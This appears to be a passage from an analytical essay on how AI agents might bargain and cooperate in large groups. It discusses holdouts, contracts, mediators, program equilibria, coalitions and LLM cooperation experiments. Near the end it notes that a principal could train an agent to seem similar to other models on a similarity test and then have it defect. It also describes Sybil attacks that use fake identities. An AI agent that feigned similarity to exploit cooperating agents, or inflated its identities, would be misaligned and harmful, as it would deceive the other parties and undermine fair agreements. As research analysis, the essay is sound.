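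Suppose the building would harm each of 10,000 homeowners by between 0 and 1 unit, with every value equally likely, and would earn the developer 6,000 units. The total harm is about 5,000 units, so the building is worth putting up. A price per member that everyone would accept has to match the highest minimum any member would take, which will be very close to 1. The club would then ask for almost 10,000 units, and the developer would refuse. If the club used the average minimum instead, it would ask for about 5,000 units and get a deal, but about half of its members would receive less than the harm they suffered.

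Better software would not solve this, because the situation meets nearly all the conditions of Mailath and Postlewaite's theorem on private valuations. Only the homeowners know how much the building would bother them, every one of them has to agree, and the total harm grows with their number. The only money comes from the developer, who cannot afford to pay everyone enough to cover the worst case. The theorem also assumes that one homeowner's harm reveals nothing about another's. The harms may well be correlated here, but using that correlation could require homeowners to bet large sums on one another's reports, which few would accept.

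One of the two charges Krier proposes to discourage holdouts is an "option fee", a regular tax on whatever price a homeowner claims. In the example, the deal goes ahead only if the price is 0.6 or less, so the fee would have to push about 4,000 homeowners into claiming less than their actual harm. Krier aims the fee at people who exaggerate their harm, but the club cannot tell them from people who really would suffer as much as they claim.

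The other charge makes anyone who vetoes a project reimburse those who lose by the veto. A homeowner who blocked this building would owe about 1,000 units, which is what the building earns minus the harm it does. Someone facing 0.9 units of harm would accept the building even without compensation. The charge would also depend on the losses others reported, and they too would have a reason to exaggerate.

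Both charges work by making refusal expensive, so the agreement is no longer purely voluntary. As Lehrer and Neeman's result suggests, a large group may have to choose between forcing a change on some members and not making it. Homeowners could accept the charges in advance by joining the club before any developer turned up, but those who never joined could still veto a change without being charged.

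Krier does not expect private bargaining to replace government. Courts would enforce the agents' contracts, democratic politics would settle the starting rights, and equal votes would decide some community questions. The state would also forbid actions whose harm nobody could put a price on, such as releasing a pathogen. It would probably also have to collect the holdout charges, at least from people who had never agreed to pay them.

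### Cheaper agreements and cheaper exits

Obadia (2026) also argues, in the thesis for Scaling Trust, a programme of the British research agency ARIA, that AI is sharply reducing the costs of finding partners, negotiating terms and enforcing agreements. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues make a similar forecast for digital markets in *The Coasean Singularity?*. An AI agent uses computing power instead of a person's time, so it can hold many negotiations at once and continue each one for longer.

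Some agreements could then become practical in much larger groups. One example that Shahidi and colleagues discuss is *deferred acceptance*, a method of matching two sides of a market, such as workers and employers. Each worker applies to their favourite employer, and each employer provisionally keeps its best applicant so far and rejects the rest. Rejected workers apply to their next choice until every worker is either matched or has no employers left to try. However many take part, no worker and employer would both prefer each other to the matches they got. Participants must rank their options, which is too much work for a person facing thousands of them but might be easy for an agent. The method relies on each pair being able to complete a match without anyone else, so it doesn't help with a public good that needs contributions from many agents.

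A single large group can also stay stable if its members spend less on coordination. When each library agent spent 0.02 units keeping up with every other member, the agreement was stable only up to 32 agents. If software cut that to 0.002 units, earnings per member would keep rising until the group reached 100.

But the same software makes it easier to form a group that leaves. When 101 agents divide 101 units by majority vote, a group of 51 can cut out the others and get 1.98 units each instead of an equal share of 1. If finding willing partners uses up more than 0.98 units per agent, leaving isn't worthwhile, but if it uses up almost nothing, some majority can gain by overturning any division.

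Shahidi and colleagues also expect congestion when messages are easy to send, as already happens with AI-written job applications, and they expect platforms to respond by charging for messages. Such charges might protect large agreements, because a group that wants to leave would also have to pay to send proposals.

### Contracts and mediators

Suppose all hundred library agents sign a contract under which every agent that runs its test collects 0.01 units from each of the other 99. If everyone tests, each agent collects 0.99 and pays 0.99, so the payments cancel. An agent that skips its test saves 0.7 but gives up the 0.99 it would have collected. In a group of N agents, the payment between any two has to be more than 0.7/(N − 1) to deter skipping, so the minimum payment shrinks as the group grows.

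A *mediator* is a program that agents can let decide for them and that publishes its full plan in advance. For the library, the plan could be to run everyone's test if all hundred agents delegate, and to run none if anyone refuses. An agent that refused would get nothing instead of 29 units.

In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) prove that contracts and mediators can both support any outcome that every player prefers to some equilibrium of the original game. Repeated play also works if the game is likely enough to continue, as does a reputation system that shows players enough of each other's history.

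The theorem holds for any number of players, but it does not overturn the earlier results. It assumes that players know each other's payoffs, with no private valuations. In the proof, the contract takes effect only if everyone accepts it, and the mediator cooperates only if everyone delegates. Both therefore have a participation threshold of 100% and share the weaknesses of such thresholds. Everyone rejecting the contract and defecting is also an equilibrium.

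Removing the need for players to accept a contract does not necessarily help them cooperate. Tewolde and colleagues cite a result by Jackson and Wilkie that players still do not cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma if each can only promise payments unilaterally.

Tewolde and colleagues compared the mechanisms by having six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, play four games in every combination, making more than 50,000 decisions in total. They told each agent to maximise its own points. In the contract and mediator versions, every agent proposed a design and the group voted for one. Each agent then decided whether to accept the winning contract or, in the mediator version, whether to delegate to the winning mediator.

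In the table, 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates. The last two columns show the reported payoffs converted to this scale.

| Mechanism | Average over four games | Prisoner's dilemma (2 players) | Public goods game (3 players) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.072 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| Repetition with the same partners | 0.587 | 0.77 | 0.33 |
| Reputation: partner's own record | 0.321 | 0.41 | 0.17 |
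| Reputation: also the records of past partners | 0.227 | 0.36 | 0.10 |
| Mediator | 0.695 | 0.83 | 0.47 |
| Contract | 0.801 | 0.84 | 0.88 |

Three of the four games had two players and the public goods game had three, so these scores are not evidence about groups of a hundred. They allow a small comparison between two and three players, because the payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma and the public goods game match. In both, cooperating gives the other players twice as much in total as the cooperator gives up, and the public goods game splits that benefit between two others. Every score except the one for contracts was lower with three players than with two. The two games also had different descriptions, so the extra player may not explain the whole difference.

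Part of the drop for mediators could come from the need for everyone to delegate. If each agent independently delegated 90% of the time, everyone would delegate in 81% of pairs but only 73% of groups of three.

The low scores for reputation are discouraging for large populations, because reputation is the only mechanism here meant for agents that keep meeting strangers. Tewolde, in *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, suggests that agents found long histories harder to interpret than a contract, and had no way to agree on a shared norm for judging those histories. Other versions of reputation might do better.

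Tewolde and colleagues also simulated what would happen if the models that earned more became more common. The scores for repetition, mediators and contracts all rose above 0.99, while the score without any mechanism fell to 0.021. This selection might never progress as far on an open platform where new agents keep arriving.

### Conditional promises and readable code

Parties can also make binding commitments without signing a joint contract. *Improving International Climate Policy via Mutually Conditional Binding Commitments* (Heitzig, Oechssler and colleagues, 2023) proposes that each country pass a law stating how much it will do if others do enough. A fixed rule then determines the largest set of actions that meets all these conditions, and each country must carry out its part.

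In one of their examples, country A offers to cut one gigatonne of carbon for every two that the world cuts, up to ten. Three other countries each offer to cut eight if the world total reaches 30. The offers add up to 34, so all four become binding. If one of the three had made no offer, the total could not have exceeded 26, and none of the remaining offers would have taken effect.

Under certain assumptions about the parties' preferences, the outcomes that no group would want to change are exactly those in the core of the original problem. Conditional promises can therefore help parties reach a stable agreement, but they cannot create one if the core is empty. The conditions in these promises also have to be strict, as with participation thresholds, or one agent could withdraw while the rest still had to test.

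In a public goods game, three players using a simple learning rule reached the core. Agents trained with reinforcement learning did better than they would have without negotiating, but they did not reach a fully stable outcome. Results in a larger climate model were mixed. All of these simulations assumed that everyone complied.

If agents can read each other's code, they can use that code to commit to cooperating. In a *program equilibrium*, each principal submits a program that reads the other programs before acting, and no principal would gain by submitting a different one. The simplest cooperative program cooperates if the other programs are identical to it and otherwise defects. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, point out that this is very fragile, since two slightly different versions of the program would defect against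 each other. In a group of a thousand agents, an extra space in one agent's code could end cooperation for everyone.

A more robust program simulates the other player's program and cooperates if that program would cooperate. To keep two such programs from simulating each other forever, each has a small probability ε of cooperating without running a simulation. With more players, a small ε is no longer enough. With three, each simulation can start two more, so the process is certain to end only if ε is at least 1/2. With a hundred, ε would have to be about 99%, so the agents would almost always cooperate without checking what the others would do.

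Cooper and colleagues solve this by giving all the programs the same random numbers, which determine how many levels of simulation to run. The programs in effect play an imaginary repeated game. With any number of players, they can sustain any outcome that gives each player more than the lowest payoff the others could force on it. The number of simulations still multiplies at each level, but most are duplicates, so programs that store their results need only one per player per level. With a hundred agents and ε = 0.01, each decision takes about 9,900 simulations on average.

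Without shared random numbers, agents cannot achieve some of these outcomes. They can still cooperate fully in the library, because each agent's payoff there is the sum of the separate effects of every agent's action.

Reading code does not solve the problem of who takes part. The programs can punish a participant that skips its test, but a principal might use the library without submitting a program. The agents would also need proof that the code they read was the code running.

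### Groups within groups

Krier suggests that agents for neighbourhoods or cities could bargain on behalf of their residents. If ten representatives spoke for a hundred agents, the number of possible coalitions would fall from about 10^30 to 1,023. In the library, representatives who could bind their members would not need an agreement with each other, because each test would cost a group of ten 1 unit and save it 3. Every group would test for its own benefit. In the diluted version, a test would save the group only 0.3 units. The ten representatives would face the same problem as ten individual agents, and only four groups would join an agreement.

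If members can leave their group, some will leave to free ride, and each group of ten will shrink to four. The ten groups would still run 40 tests in total, ten times as many as a single agreement would produce. With 25 separate groups of exactly four, all hundred agents would test. An agent that quit would save 1 unit but lose 1.2, because its three partners would also stop testing. The partners would have no reason to resume, since each would get 28.8 without testing and 28.7 if all three joined another group and tested.

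*Coalition-structured governance improves cooperation to provide public goods* (2019) also argues for dividing a population into coalitions. In the library, however, this works only if the groups are the right size. In the diluted version with a hundred agents, any group with fewer than 34 members would achieve nothing.

Representatives do not solve the problem of private valuations either. Mailath and Postlewaite's theorem covers every procedure that meets its conditions, including those that pass reports up through several levels. A representative could avoid the theorem's result by committing members who would have refused, but the agreement would then lack those members' consent.

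### One agent for many users

A platform could also serve everyone with a single agent, which often worked better than a team in experiments by Paliskara and colleagues. That leaves only one party, as long as users have no alternative. Shahidi and colleagues call agents that a platform provides "bowling-shoe" agents, as opposed to agents that users bring themselves. The platform's agent is convenient, but it may steer users towards whatever benefits the platform.

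If users can bring their own agents, they again have an incentive to free-ride. A library user that switched to a private agent and ran no test would gain 0.7 units if the shared agent kept testing for the others. Users who stayed with the shared agent might exaggerate how urgent their work was, since that agent would have to decide whose work came first.

### Agents that decide alike

Similar agents might cooperate without a representative or a contract. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) told models in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma how similar the other player's decision-making was to their own. Six of the nine models always defected at 0% similarity and always cooperated at 100%, with full cooperation starting somewhere between 60% and 80%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level.

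Five of the models also played a three-player public goods game, and only Gemini 3 Flash still cooperated at high rates. Kundu and colleagues suggest a reason. If each of the other two players has a 50% chance of making the same choice as the agent, both will do so only 25% of the time.

However, cooperation can be worthwhile even if only one of them follows. The benefits in this game add up, so whether cooperation is worthwhile depends on the average number of followers. In Kundu and colleagues' own formal model, similarity above 50% is enough with two or three players. In the library, the required similarity falls as the group grows, to 2.4% with a hundred agents. The models may therefore be abandoning cooperation in larger groups for a bad reason.

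Kundu and colleagues also prove a general guarantee, but this one weakens as the number of players grows. If all n players have similarity b to each other, a stable outcome falls short of the best common strategy by at most 1 − bⁿ⁻¹ times the range of possible payoffs. At 95% similarity, the maximum shortfall is 5% of the range with two players, 37% with ten and 99% with a hundred. The guarantee is weak for large groups because it has to cover games where one dissenter can ruin the result, such as an agreement that needs every signature.

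The similarity score may also be meaningless. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 responded to high scores even when told that the scores came from comparing random coin tosses or die rolls. Models also tended to overestimate their similarity to other models after reading those models' reasoning. A principal could exploit this by training an agent to resemble the others on the test and then instructing it to defect.

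### Copied identities

A person or organisation can also create many false identities to gain more influence, which is called a *Sybil attack*. Shahidi and colleagues expect AI agents to make such attacks harder to detect. If a homeowner registered 1,000 extra identities with Krier's club and the developer paid 5,000 units, that homeowner would collect about 455 units, while everyone else's payment would fall from 0.50 to 0.45. A land registry could expose the fraud, but no such registry exists for users of a public code library. False identities could also vote for a contract or mediator that favoured their owner.

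Requiring a login does not stop this, because people can open a new account after the platform closes their old one. Shahidi and colleagues describe *proof of personhood*, which checks that each account belongs to a different person. The World Foundation, for example, does this by scanning people's irises. Such systems need very wide adoption to make much difference, and they do not suit companies, which will be the principals of many agents.

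One principal may also have good reasons to run fifty agents. If each agent runs a useful test, the group should count fifty contributions, but if they vote on the terms of the agreement, it should count them as one party.
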